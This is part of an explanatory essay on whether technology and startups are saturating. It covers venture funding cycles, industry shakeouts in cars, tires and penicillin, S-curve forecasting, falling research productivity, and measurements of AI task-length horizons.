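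### Signs that distinguish a cycle from saturation

The table compares what each explanation predicts with what happened in the two slumps.

| Sign | In a cycle | Under saturation | 2000–2003 | 2022–2024 and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding when money gets cheaper | Recovers | Stays low | Stayed low, although rates fell from 6.5% to 1% | Recovered, mostly in AI |
| Breadth across sectors | Most sectors fall | Only full markets fall | Internet fell sharply, biotechnology held steady | Funding outside AI more than halved from 2021 to 2025 |
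| Share prices | Fall while sales keep growing | Fall as sales flatten | Nasdaq fell 77% while internet use grew | Nasdaq fell first, software growth slowed later |
| Customer growth | Continues | Flattens | Continued | Flat for smartphones, rapid for AI |

The dot-com bust fails the first two tests for a cycle, yet the internet was nowhere near saturated. Investors had lost faith in one kind of company, and lower interest rates didn't restore it. They needed evidence that internet companies could make money for shareholders, and ten successful listings in the last quarter of 2004 supplied some. The breadth of a slowdown is also misleading, because investors can abandon a single sector whether or not it is saturated. Some of the damage did spread to companies whose only connection to the dot-coms was a shared investor. Howell and colleagues cite research by their coauthor Richard Townsend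 showing that venture firms with a lot of money in information technology were more likely to stop funding their biotechnology companies after the crash.

Customer growth is the most reliable of the four signs, since it measures the market directly. By that standard, the bust of 2000 was a cycle. The slump of 2022 began as one too, but the recovery has been concentrated in AI. According to Dominguez, AI companies took 82.7% of US deal value in the first nine months of 2026. International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) gives AI's global share for the third quarter as almost two thirds. If a lack of money were the only thing holding back older kinds of software startup, they should have recovered more by now. They may be short of customers, or investors may just prefer AI.

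#### When a boom hides saturation

Cycles and saturation can also happen together, and a boom makes saturation harder to see. Suppose a software company has 1,000 customers, of which 300 are venture-funded startups. In a boom the number of startups doubles to 600, and the company's customer base grows by 30% even if it wins no new customers among ordinary businesses. When the boom ends and half the startups close, the company's main market has already been full for years, but the slump seems to be what stopped its growth.

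Investors can also pay for growth directly, as Uber's did by subsidizing rides. Customers who leave once the price covers the cost were part of the market only at the subsidized price.

The existence of cycles doesn't refute Luttig. The boom that began shortly after he wrote his essay seemed to contradict him and the slump that followed seemed to support him, but neither had much to do with how many people still lacked a smartphone. To test his claim, one would compare similar points in successive cycles, such as the peaks of 2000 and 2021, and check whether startups in the same market were finding customers more slowly. Cycles also can't easily explain the fall in the number of fast-growing young firms between 2000 and 2011, which continued through the recovery of the mid-2000s.

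### How the 2026 boom could end

The boom of 2026 could also turn into a bust while AI keeps improving. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, investors repeatedly changed their minds that autumn about how much AI companies would earn. The Bank called the financing of AI investment "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one market had become more likely to spread to others.

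Debt now finances much of the investment in AI. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. Together with chipmakers and data-center operators, they are borrowing more than the British government. The Bank expects the industry to need still more financing in 2027, including from riskier lenders.

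Debt makes a bust easier to start, because a company has to pay its lenders on schedule even when its customers arrive late. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion to build data centers that earn $600 million a year before interest. At an interest rate of 5%, it pays $500 million a year and makes a profit of $100 million. If it has to renew the loan at 7%, it pays $700 million and loses $100 million, even though its chips, models and customers haven't changed. Borrowing costs have been rising, and the Bank thinks the AI boom's own demand for money may be part of the reason.

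Share prices are another weak point. *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026), a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, summarizes the Bank of England's view that share prices still looked high on some measures after sharp falls and depended on technology companies earning the profits investors expect from AI.

Venture funding may already be past its peak for the year. US startups raised about $103 billion in the third quarter, half the quarterly pace of the first six months. One or two rounds the size of Anthropic's would have closed most of that gap, so the drop should not be called the start of a slump. Worldwide, KPMG counted $170.9 billion for the quarter, much of it in a few very large AI rounds (Financial News, *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter*, 2026). The Federal Reserve's decision came too late in the quarter to have had much effect.

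If a bust comes, the people who said in 2020 that startups had run out of room to grow will probably say so again. They would need to show that customers had stopped signing up or that AI models had stopped improving. But a bust could itself slow improvement in the models, because training them is expensive. That would make it even harder to tell whether the investment cycle or a limit to the technology had caused the slowdown.

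## Why the number of firms falls while a technology improves

The number of firms in a young industry often falls while customers are still arriving and investors are still interested. Open University's *Live fast, die young* compares American car makers, which peaked at 271 firms in 1909, with personal computer makers, which peaked at 286 in 1987. A shakeout followed in both industries. The number of computer makers in the mid-1990s would have been a poor guide to whether the personal computer was nearing its limits, because most people were about to buy one.

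In 1982, the economists Michael Gort and Steven Klepper documented this pattern in many industries. Agarwal (1998) extended their data to 1991 in *Evolutionary trends of industry variables* and found that the pattern held. The number of firms commonly falls by 30% to 80%, according to RPI's page on the work of Ken Simons, one of Klepper's coauthors.

### Cars, tires, televisions and penicillin

The most detailed evidence comes from *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms* (Klepper and Simons, 1997), which follows four American industries from their first sales. The table's firm counts for cars, tires and televisions come from *Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries* (Klepper), and those for penicillin come from *Entry and Shakeout in Dynamic Oligopoly* (Hünermund, Schmidt-Dengler and Takahashi, 2014). The innovation trends come from AcaWiki's summary of the 1997 study.

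| Industry | Firms at peak | Firms later | New and better products after the shakeout began | Better production methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 272 | 9 | Declined | Increased for many years |
| Tires | 278 | 43 | Declined | Increased for many years |
| Televisions | 105 | 21 | Increased | Most at the start, then fewer |
| Penicillin | 30 | About 9 | Increased | Most at the start, then fewer |

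Some kind of innovation was therefore increasing during each shakeout, but not the same kind in every industry.

A technology can improve while the number of firms making it falls, as happened with tires in the 1920s. Buenstorf and Klepper report in *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation* that the number of tire firms fell from 278 in 1922 to 122 in 1929, although the industry's output grew strongly. Tire firms received 519 tire patents between 1911 and 1920 and 1,649 in the following decade.

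The number of penicillin producers peaked in 1952 and had fallen by 70% by the early 1980s. Sales kept growing until 1974, and the amount of penicillin the best molds could produce rose almost exponentially. The price fell by about 98% between 1946 and 1956, after inflation. Few producers exited by merging with a rival; Hünermund and colleagues cite a figure of 3% of exits after the peak.

The table shows that the number of firms can fall steeply during rapid technological progress. Klepper and Simons chose these industries because their shakeouts were extreme, so we can't infer from the table what happens in an average industry.

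### Research that pays only for large firms

Firms that entered early were much more likely to become leaders. In tires, 11 of the 105 firms that entered between 1901 and 1911 became leaders, compared with 5 of the 406 that entered between 1912 and 1925. In televisions, 7 of the 72 firms that entered by 1948 did, compared with 1 of the 84 that entered later.

Klepper attributes the fall to the cost of research, which is the same however many units a firm sells. Suppose a project costs $500,000 and cuts the cost of making a tire by $1 for a year, until rivals copy it. A firm that sells 2 million tires a year gains $1.5 million. A firm that sells 200,000 would lose $300,000, so it leaves the research to others. The large firm's higher profits encourage it to expand, which pushes down the price of tires. By the time the small firm has copied one improvement, the large firm has made another.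 Eventually the price is too low for even a very capable newcomer to make money, so firms stop entering while the smallest ones keep leaving.

On this account, firms disappear because their rivals improve the product or make it more cheaply. Klepper credits the leading tire firms with nearly all of the 16 major innovations that tire producers made between 1895 and 1940.

Early entrants may also have been better firms to begin with, so it is hard to say how much of the leaders' success came from being early. Many of the first television makers already made radios, and the makers without radio experience were the first to disappear. Klepper's model allows for this by letting some firms be better at research than others.

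Losing startups in a shakeout can also harm an industry later. Klepper notes that the American car, tire and television industries all declined after new firms stopped entering, and he partly blames the limited vision of the established firms. But cars and televisions kept improving, with foreign companies increasingly responsible for the improvements.

### A single invention that favors large firms

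*The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* (1994), by Boyan Jovanovic and Glenn MacDonald, proposes a more sudden mechanism. An invention raises the output at which a firm is most efficient, and only some firms manage to adopt it. Suppose customers want 10 million tires a year and a firm is most efficient when it makes 100,000. The market has room for 100 firms. If a new machine raises the efficient output to 1 million, the market has room for only ten, unless lower prices attract many more buyers.

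For tires, Jovanovic and MacDonald identified the invention as the Banbury mixer of 1916, a machine that blends rubber with chemicals. Buenstorf and Klepper tested this by searching patent records. If tire firms had struggled to master the mixer, many of them would probably have patented improvements related to it in the early 1920s. But only 17 patents mentioned Banbury, and 15 of those came from the machine's inventor. The mixer's manufacturer also helped customers fit it into their factories.

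The cord tire was the subject of many more patents (152). It used strong parallel threads instead of woven fabric, so it ran cooler and lasted longer. Its share of sales rose from 10% in 1917 to about 48% in 1922, and by 1925 nearly every tire was a cord tire. Firms that already made cord tires in 1920 were about half as likely as other tire firms to leave the industry in any later year.

Klepper was testing a rival to his own theory, and patents are imperfect evidence. A machine that any firm can buy might favor large factories even if tire makers patent nothing as a result. Still, the cord tire seems to have mattered more than the mixer.

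Klepper and Simons also reject the idea that shakeouts generally begin when buyers settle on one design, having found no single invention or standard that set off the shakeouts in their four industries. According to the RPI page, the share of firms leaving each year stayed roughly constant, and the number of firms fell because new ones stopped entering. Tires don't fit that description well. Buenstorf and Klepper found that the average share of tire firms leaving each year rose from 7.6% between 1905 and 1922 to 19.7% between 1922 and 1930. The cord tire explains this rise in exits, though a gradual research race may explain why the leaders were ahead.

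### Why faster progress can bring an earlier shakeout

*Creative Destruction in Industries* (Jovanovic and Tse, 2006) links the fall in the number of firms to the replacement of equipment they bought when the industry was new. Each year's new machines are more productive than the last, which pushes down the price of the product. A firm keeps an old machine as long as the revenue from it covers its upkeep, then has to buy a new one or leave the industry. Many firms bought their first machines at about the same time, so they face this choice together, and some of them leave.

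In the model, the product's price falls at the same rate, *g*, at which new machines improve. If the price starts at *p* and a machine costs *c* a year to maintain, its revenue no longer exceeds its maintenance cost after *T* years, when *pe*<sup>−*gT*</sup> = *c*. Faster progress makes *T* shorter. With the values Jovanovic and Tse fitted to their data, the shakeout comes after about 31 years if the price falls 5% a year and after about 11 if it falls 20%.

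The data broadly fit the model. The price of fluorescent lamps fell by 21% a year, and their shakeout began after two years. The price of zippers fell by 4% a year, and their shakeout began after 63 years. Across eight products, the model accounts for about half of the variation in when shakeouts began. Electric shavers are an exception. Their shakeout began after eight years, although their price fell by only 5% a year.

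Eight products is a small sample, and the dates are debatable. Television's shakeout began after 33 years if the industry started in 1929, but commercial sales didn't take off until after the Second World War. Jovanovic and Tse therefore repeated the test with 16 products, measuring from when firms began to rush in, and again found earlier shakeouts where prices fell faster.

They also found that airlines leaving the US industry had older planes, with an average age of 17 years compared with 10.4 for the survivors. The evidence was weaker for another prediction, that if firms exit when equipment needs replacing, new firms should often enter at the same time to supply the new equipment. Across 33 products, unusual rises in entry and exit had an average correlation of about zero, although in another test they tended to cluster in time.

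The link between progress and timing is the most important finding here for premise 2. If shakeouts tend to come sooner where technology improves faster, an early fall in the number of firms is, if anything, a sign of rapid progress up to that point, though people often take it as a sign of a slowdown. It doesn't guarantee that progress will continue, because Jovanovic and Tse measured price declines before the shakeout in their main test. The later growth in tire patents and penicillin yields is better evidence on whether progress continues.

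### Thompson's comparison with car makers

Thompson's 2020 essay in Stratechery counts new American car companies, not the total in business. The first appeared in 1895, followed by 34 more in the next five years, 233 in the decade after that and 168 between 1910 and 1919. New companies kept getting rarer, and by the 1980s there were none. Thompson wrote that GM, Ford and Chrysler already dominated by 1920, which is a little early because Chrysler only took its name in 1925. By 1930, the three had more than 80% of the market.

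Thompson used this history to argue that a technology's effects can keep growing after new companies stop appearing. Most of the car's effects on American life, such as the spread of suburbs and big-box stores, came in the second half of the twentieth century. This part of his argument has held up well, both for cars and in the industries that Klepper and Simons studied. It is harder to judge for the internet. Phones and cloud computing have become more important since 2020, partly because people use them to reach AI, but much of that AI comes from new companies, so we don't know how much the internet's effects would have grown without those companies.

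He also argued that there might be no major new kind of computing coming soon. People once had to bring punched cards to a mainframe and wait for the results. Later they had computers on their desks, and then phones and the cloud let them compute anywhere at any time. Thompson saw this as the natural endpoint, and suggested that Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Google could be the GM, Ford and Chrysler of this century.

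That prediction failed within three years, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Thompson's sequence describes where and when people can use a computer, and it may well be complete, but AI changed what the computer can do. Anthropic didn't exist when he wrote, and no American car company founded after 1920 had a comparable rise in the decades he describes. But he was partly right about the established companies, since Google makes some of the leading AI models and the large cloud companies supply much of the computing power.

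### Industries where no shakeout came

Shakeouts may be less common than studies of manufactured products suggest. *Industry Shakeouts after an Innovation Breakthrough* (2024), a Census Bureau working paper, searched the whole US economy for industries with sudden, lasting rises in the number of firms. It found that most of these rises were not followed by a shakeout, perhaps because large firms in those industries had little cost advantage. It also found that such rises have become rarer over the past forty years, which gives some support to the view that startups have fewer new openings.

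Buenstorf and Klepper cite research showing that the number of American laser producers grew for 35 years before a shakeout cut it by half in about ten. Different lasers produced different wavelengths, so a laser for reading barcodes hardly competed with one for cutting steel. Large firms had no general advantage until one type, the solid-state laser, became good enough to take over uses previously served by other types.

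The number of software firms may or may not fall as the technology improves. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so a large company can spread the cost of its research over millions of customers, as in Klepper's theory. *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries* (Beraja and Buera, 2025) gives several digital examples of concentration, including search engines and the thousands of online marketplaces that appeared in the late 1990s. But the markets for pizzeria software and funeral home software are almost as separate as those for two kinds of laser, and many small vendors can survive in such markets. Old machines also matter less, because software companies can often update their products without building a new factory.

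Leading companies also last longer in some parts of the economy than in others. *Superstar Firms through the Generations* (Ma, Pugsley and colleagues, 2025) found that the top American manufacturers of the 1910s, 1950s and 2010s mostly dated from around 1900. It found no similarly dominant generation of firms in retail and wholesale. Thompson's comparison depends on the technology giants being more like manufacturers than like retailers or wholesalers.

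### Whether AI is approaching a shakeout

Beraja and Buera studied venture-funded firms in 155 digital and AI markets, such as machine-learning applications and consumer payments. In almost all of them, the number of active firms had peaked in recent years, and Beraja and Buera conclude that these industries are still at an early stage. That seems reasonable, but a recent peak doesn't show whether a shakeout has begun, because a number that is still growing also has its highest value in the latest year.

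They also compared large firms (at the 90th percentile of size) with small ones (at the 10th). In the median market, the large firms were 40 times as big as the small ones. Among car makers, they were 33 times as big when the number of firms peaked. In Beraja and Buera's model, a large gap leads to a sharper shakeout, because small firms stay mainly for the chance of becoming large and leave once others have taken the market.

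Companies that train leading AI models fit Klepper's theory well. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so the company with the most customers can afford the most research. Chips may also create the problem Jovanovic and Tse describe, because a company that bought chips during the boom will have to replace them or fall behind. Startups that use other companies' models to build products for separate trades are more like the early laser firms, but a general-purpose AI agent that could do the work of many specialized products might bring them into competition all at once.

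The large number of US startups now raising their first venture round suggests that new firms are still entering, but this is little reassurance about the next few years. About 13 tire makers a year entered the industry until 1916, and 42 a year between 1917 and 1922, just before its shakeout. More than half of the firms in that last rush survived less than five years. A lasting drop in new entrants while AI became cheaper and more widely used would be a better sign of an AI shakeout than closures alone, since startups often fail in good times too.

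## Saturation of one technology and growth of technology as a whole

According to premise 3, saturation in markets such as smartphones and office software is evidence that technology as a whole is levelling off. The tire and penicillin industries give some reason to doubt this, since their products kept improving while firms disappeared. But improvement can also stop, and some well-known economists think it has been getting harder almost everywhere for decades.

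### Users, performance and output per worker

People who say a technology is growing may mean that it has more users, works better, or raises the value of what a worker produces in an hour.

The number of users has the most obvious limit. Nearly every American home has had a refrigerator since the 1960s, so sales have depended mostly on replacements and new households. Yet refrigerators have kept improving. A typical new one is larger than one sold in the early 1970s and uses roughly a quarter of the electricity. Similarly, American smartphone ownership has stopped rising, but the phones' chips keep getting faster.

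Output per worker can take much longer to respond than either of the others. The economic historian Paul David described one case in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machines in American factories. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old layout of shafts and belts, so electricity would have looked disappointing in 1905 if judged by output per worker. The big gains came in the 1920s, when factories put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the work.

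Luttig and Smith's evidence is mostly about users and the time they spend online. Supporting premise 3 also requires showing that saturated markets stop technical progress. The one plausible connection is that sales pay for research, but research depends on the level of sales, which can stay high after growth ends. A company that sells 200 million phones every year can still spread the cost of developing a better camera over all of them.

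### Why early data hide a ceiling

The equation for the logistic curve can also be written with the ceiling as a separate quantity:

*dN/dt* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*)

Here *N* is the size of whatever is growing, such as the number of users, and *dN/dt* is how fast it is rising. *r* is the growth rate when *N* is tiny, and *K* is the ceiling. The term in brackets is the share of the ceiling still unused. When *N* reaches half of *K*, the growth rate has fallen to half of *r*. This is the inflection point, after which each year adds less than the one before.

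Suppose *r* is 50% a year and *N* has reached 5 million users. If the ceiling is 100 million, the growth rate is 50% × 0.95, or 47.5%. If the ceiling is 1 billion, the growth rate is 50% × 0.995, or 49.75%. The second ceiling is ten times the first, but the growth rates differ by only 2.25 percentage points. An error of 5% in each year's count would typically change the measured growth rate by about three times that difference.

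The difference is obvious once *N* reaches 50 million, when growth is 25% in the smaller market and 47.5% in the larger one. But the smaller market takes about six years to reach that point, and it is half full by then.

In a 2020 blog post, *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, Constance Crozier, then an engineering researcher at Oxford, added noise to a known logistic curve and refitted it as each new data point arrived. The estimated ceiling varied widely until the data had passed the turning point. Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis had quantified this uncertainty in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), using about 35,000 fits to simulated data. They found that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one about nine times in ten. To apply this rule, a forecaster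 must know that the curve is at least half complete, which is usually what is in dispute.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, thinks noise is only part of the difficulty. A logistic curve has three unknowns, so three perfect measurements would identify it. But in *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, he points out that many S-shaped curves are not logistic. The term *N*/*K* in the logistic equation slows growth in a particular way, and real processes may slow in other ways.

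For example, suppose growth in the market of 100 million depends on 1 − (*N*/*K*)², so the ceiling slows growth less at first. At 5 million users, the growth rate is 49.9%. A forecaster who assumed a logistic curve would conclude that the ceiling was more than 1,000 million. More data of the same quality wouldn't help, because the mistake is in the assumed shape of the curve. Armstrong's example is a product whose first buyers are enthusiasts. If ordinary customers behave differently, sales to enthusiasts give no information about where the market will level off.

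He adds that forecasters can sometimes find the limit to growth using information other than the growth data. A disease can't infect more people than there are, and a phone company can't sell a first phone to someone who already has one. This is why Luttig could be fairly confident about smartphones, but nobody has a similar count of how many useful inventions remain.

### How successive S-curves add up

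The total output of a series of technologies can keep growing indefinitely even if each one levels off. For example, each technology might follow a logistic curve with *r* at 50% a year, have a ceiling ten times as high as the last one's, and reach its turning point ten years later. Their combined output would then grow tenfold every decade, or about 26% a year on average. Within each decade, annual growth would range from 20%, when the older technology is flattening and its successor is still small, to 32%.

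Suppose one of these technologies has no successor. Growth falls to 20% a year, as it does in an ordinary lull, but four years later it is down to about 4%. Someone who sees only the first slow year can't tell the two cases apart.

Computer chips made this kind of switch in the 2000s. Processor clock speeds rose from a few megahertz around 1980 to more than 3 gigahertz, then almost stopped because faster chips got too hot. Manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead. Later, graphics chips, which run thousands of simple calculations at once, took over AI training. A chart of clock speeds alone would make chips look like a technology that saturated about twenty years ago.

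No faster technology has replaced the jet airliner for passenger travel. Steam trains replaced horses, and cars and propeller planes followed. The Boeing 707 jet entered service in 1958, and today's airliners are no faster. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it was expensive to run and airlines never replaced it. Passenger numbers kept growing for decades after speeds levelled off, the reverse of what happened with refrigerators.

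The successive-curves argument shows that saturation in one technology is compatible with continued growth, but it doesn't guarantee that a new technology will arrive on time. Its examples are also easy to choose after the fact, because a historian of computing can draw a line through whichever technology came next, while people tend to forget fields that had no successor technology. We need evidence from many technologies to judge whether new curves are becoming scarcer.

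### Falling research productivity

The best evidence of this kind is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They measure research productivity, the rate of improvement per unit of research effort. They mostly calculate effort as research spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have paid for.

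Chips are their clearest case. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, doubling about every two years. But keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. The table gives their estimates for chips and other areas.

| What improved | Period | Change in research productivity per year |
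|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% to +1.3% |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | −3.5% |
| Years of life saved from cancer, per clinical trial | 1975–2006 | −5.7% |
| Productivity of the whole US economy | 1930s–2015 | −5.1% |

The range for crops depends on whether the definition of research includes crop protection as well as seeds. Cotton is an exception under the broader definition, but most of the results are in the same direction.

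We would expect research productivity to decline within one product if technology advances through successive S-curves. Researchers use up the best ideas for improving corn, and then some move to problems where progress is easier. If enough new problems opened up, research productivity in the whole economy could stay constant while it fell for each product. The last row of the table is therefore the most worrying, because it covers the whole US economy. Since the 1930s, US research effort has grown 23-fold and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

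This is a much stronger argument for general limits than anything about smartphones or startups. It covers farming and medicine as well as computing, and it has a simple explanation, which is that people tend to make the easier discoveries first. But it shows that growth takes more and more research effort, not that growth is about to end. Growth continued because research effort kept rising. At the rate of decline in the last row, the US has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growth constant.

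Human researchers alone can't sustain that doubling forever. Jones has argued in later work that much of US growth since the 1950s came from changes with natural limits, such as longer schooling and a growing share of workers in research. Other countries can add researchers for a while, and AI may be able to do some of the research. In either case, the limit depends on how quickly research effort can grow.

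#### How hard each doubling became

Chips look like one of the worst cases in the yearly figures because they improved far faster than anything else in the table, so researchers used up ideas sooner. Bloom and colleagues therefore also estimate how much harder research becomes for a given amount of progress. By their estimates, maintaining the same growth rate takes only about 15% more research effort after the number of transistors on a chip doubles, but more than eight times as much after the productivity of the whole economy doubles.

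Technologies can therefore differ enormously in how quickly they become harder to improve. In 1971, progress in chips and average progress across the economy would have been poor guides to each other's future.

#### Whether the measure is fair

One objection is that Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentages. Average American corn yields have risen by about two bushels per acre each year since the 1950s. Two bushels is 4% of a yield of 50 but only 1.3% of 150, so a steady gain in bushels counts as a slowdown. Thomas Philippon argues in *Additive Growth* (2022) that productivity in whole economies has also tended to grow by fixed amounts. If he is right, part of the measured fall in research productivity comes from expecting exponential growth.

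Measuring yield gains in bushels rather than percentages reduces the apparent decline in corn research productivity but doesn't eliminate it, because research effort rose many times over while the yearly gain stayed about the same. A steady gain of two bushels a year is also linear growth, not exponential. The choice of units matters even more for chips. The first doubling after 1971 added a couple of thousand transistors to a chip, whereas a doubling in 2014 added billions. Research productivity can therefore appear to fall sharply when measured by percentage growth and rise sharply when measured by transistors added.

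Research spending is also an imperfect measure of effort. Companies may relabel ordinary work as research to get a tax break, or spend money copying a rival's drug. These problems make the exact factor of 41 doubtful, but they would have to be very large to reverse the trend.

### Gordon and American productivity

Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) argues from living standards that US growth has slowed. Output per hour in the US grew by 2.82% a year from 1920 to 1970 and by 1.62% a year from 1970 to 2014. It doubles in about 25 years at the first rate and about 43 years at the second.

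Gordon attributes the earlier growth to a cluster of inventions from the late nineteenth century, including electric power, the internal combustion engine and indoor plumbing. Many of their benefits could happen only once, such as freeing households from carrying water from a well and removing horses from city streets. Computers and the internet brought another rise in productivity from the mid-1990s, but it lasted about ten years. In Gordon's view, they transformed entertainment and communication far more than food, housing or transport.

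He expected output per hour to grow by about 1.2% a year from 2015 to 2040, and thought AI and robots would change the economy gradually. Growth has been somewhat faster than that since 2019, at roughly 2% a year, but it is still well below the rate from 1920 to 1970, so the productivity figures so far don't prove him wrong.

The usual reply is that official statistics miss much of what technology provides. Maps, search engines and video calls are free, so they add little to measured output even when people value them highly. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being* (2019), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers, found that the median US user of Facebook, which is also free, would want about $48 to give it up for a month.

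However, statisticians also missed much of the benefit of antibiotics and air conditioning, so missing value can explain the slowdown only if they miss more of it now than they used to. Chad Syverson tested this idea in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017). If productivity had kept growing after 2004 at its earlier pace, US output in 2015 would have been about $2.7 trillion higher. Most estimates of the internet's unmeasured value were far smaller. Productivity growth had also slowed in many other countries, and the slowdown was no larger in those that produced or used more information technology. Mismeasurement probably accounts for some of the slowdown, but not most of it.

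Gordon and Bloom's evidence makes premise 3's conclusion more plausible but doesn't support its reasoning. The slowdown in output per hour began around 1970, before Apple or Microsoft existed, and research productivity had been falling since the 1930s. Both trends continued through some of the best decades for venture-funded startups. If technology is reaching general limits, those limits seem to have little to do with the state of the startup market in any given year.

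### What measures of AI show

AI is the obvious candidate for the next curve, so it matters whether AI itself is slowing down. The number of AI users isn't inherently tied to AI's abilities, as explained above, so the relevant measures are its performance and the computing power behind it.

#### Length of tasks

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, then has AI models try the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model would complete in half of its attempts. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people two hours, though the model often works much faster.

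METR originally found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, growing a little over threefold a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

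In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth in time horizons, then about tenfold a year, would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The fast growth came with reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. Developers could expand this training quickly while it used only a small part of their computing power. A method that uses 1% of the available computing power can easily grow thirtyfold, but one that uses half can only double. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when horizons were still growing about tenfold a year, though the forecast has another year to run.

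These measurements have become less precise as models improve. When Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, reviewed her predictions in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The tests contained few tasks that long. METR (2026) had already increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more, but only from 14 to 31. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When models approach the maximum score on a test, their measured progress can level off even if their abilities are still improving.

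The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts that METR had left out. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. But the doubling time never moved by more than 10%, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number leaves their growth rate unchanged. The result could still be wrong if METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, and the available data weren't enough to check whether it had.

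Each doubling also may not represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. It found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The paper doesn't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. If anything, its result makes the recent growth more impressive than the growth from 2023 to early 2025, some of which was in the easy range.

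#### Fitting curves to the same data

Two papers from February 2026 show how much a forecast depends on the choice of curve. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extends an exponential trend in METR's time horizons for ten GPT models, measured at an 80% success rate, to the end of 2030. The method can't detect a ceiling because it fits a straight line, which has no upper limit, to the logarithm of the horizon.

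In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to 15 leading models released up to November 2025. Their best fit put the turning point on June 6, 2025, which would mean that growth in minutes per month was already slowing.

This curve was out of date almost immediately. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the turning point. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, which came out two months after the supposed turning point, so the ceiling could hardly have been much above four and a half hours. Before the paper appeared, METR had already estimated a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5.

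The logistic curve had fitted the older data well partly because Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes. A 10% error on a 160-minute horizon is 16 minutes, while even a prediction of zero for a 4-minute horizon is wrong by only 4 minutes. The last few models therefore determined most of the fit. METR measures errors in percentages, which gives the older models more influence. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of fit aren't directly comparable.

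Their second model is more interesting because it includes a version of successive S-curves. It multiplies two logistic curves, one for an AI model's basic abilities and one for its ability to reason step by step. They prove that a product of such curves looks roughly exponential until the last one passes its turning point, then flattens. For example, if four components each grow by 20% a year, their product grows by about 107% a year. After two have flattened, the product grows by 44% a year, and after all four have, it stops growing.

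They estimated that basic abilities passed the turning point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass it in June 2026. Their model roughly matched METR's old seven-month trend until July 2026 and predicted a plateau afterwards. Both forecasts were too low. Doubling every seven months from one hour in March 2025 would have put the horizon at about five hours in July 2026, but models had passed that months earlier.

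Ge and colleagues described their model as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast. Its failure doesn't answer their main objection, which is that continued exponential growth depends on new breakthroughs and "there is no guarantee" that these will keep coming. METR rejects a logistic fit because it sees no slowdown and because small changes in early data lead to very different ceilings. This sensitivity is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling, but one may still exist.

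#### Tasks without an answer key

Time horizons mainly cover tasks that a computer can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when success is easy to check, so abilities could level off in some kinds of work while they keep growing in others.

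Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that results from inside companies are much less impressive. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares METR-style estimates of models' time horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on real research work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. From June to October, OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly than the benchmark trends implied.

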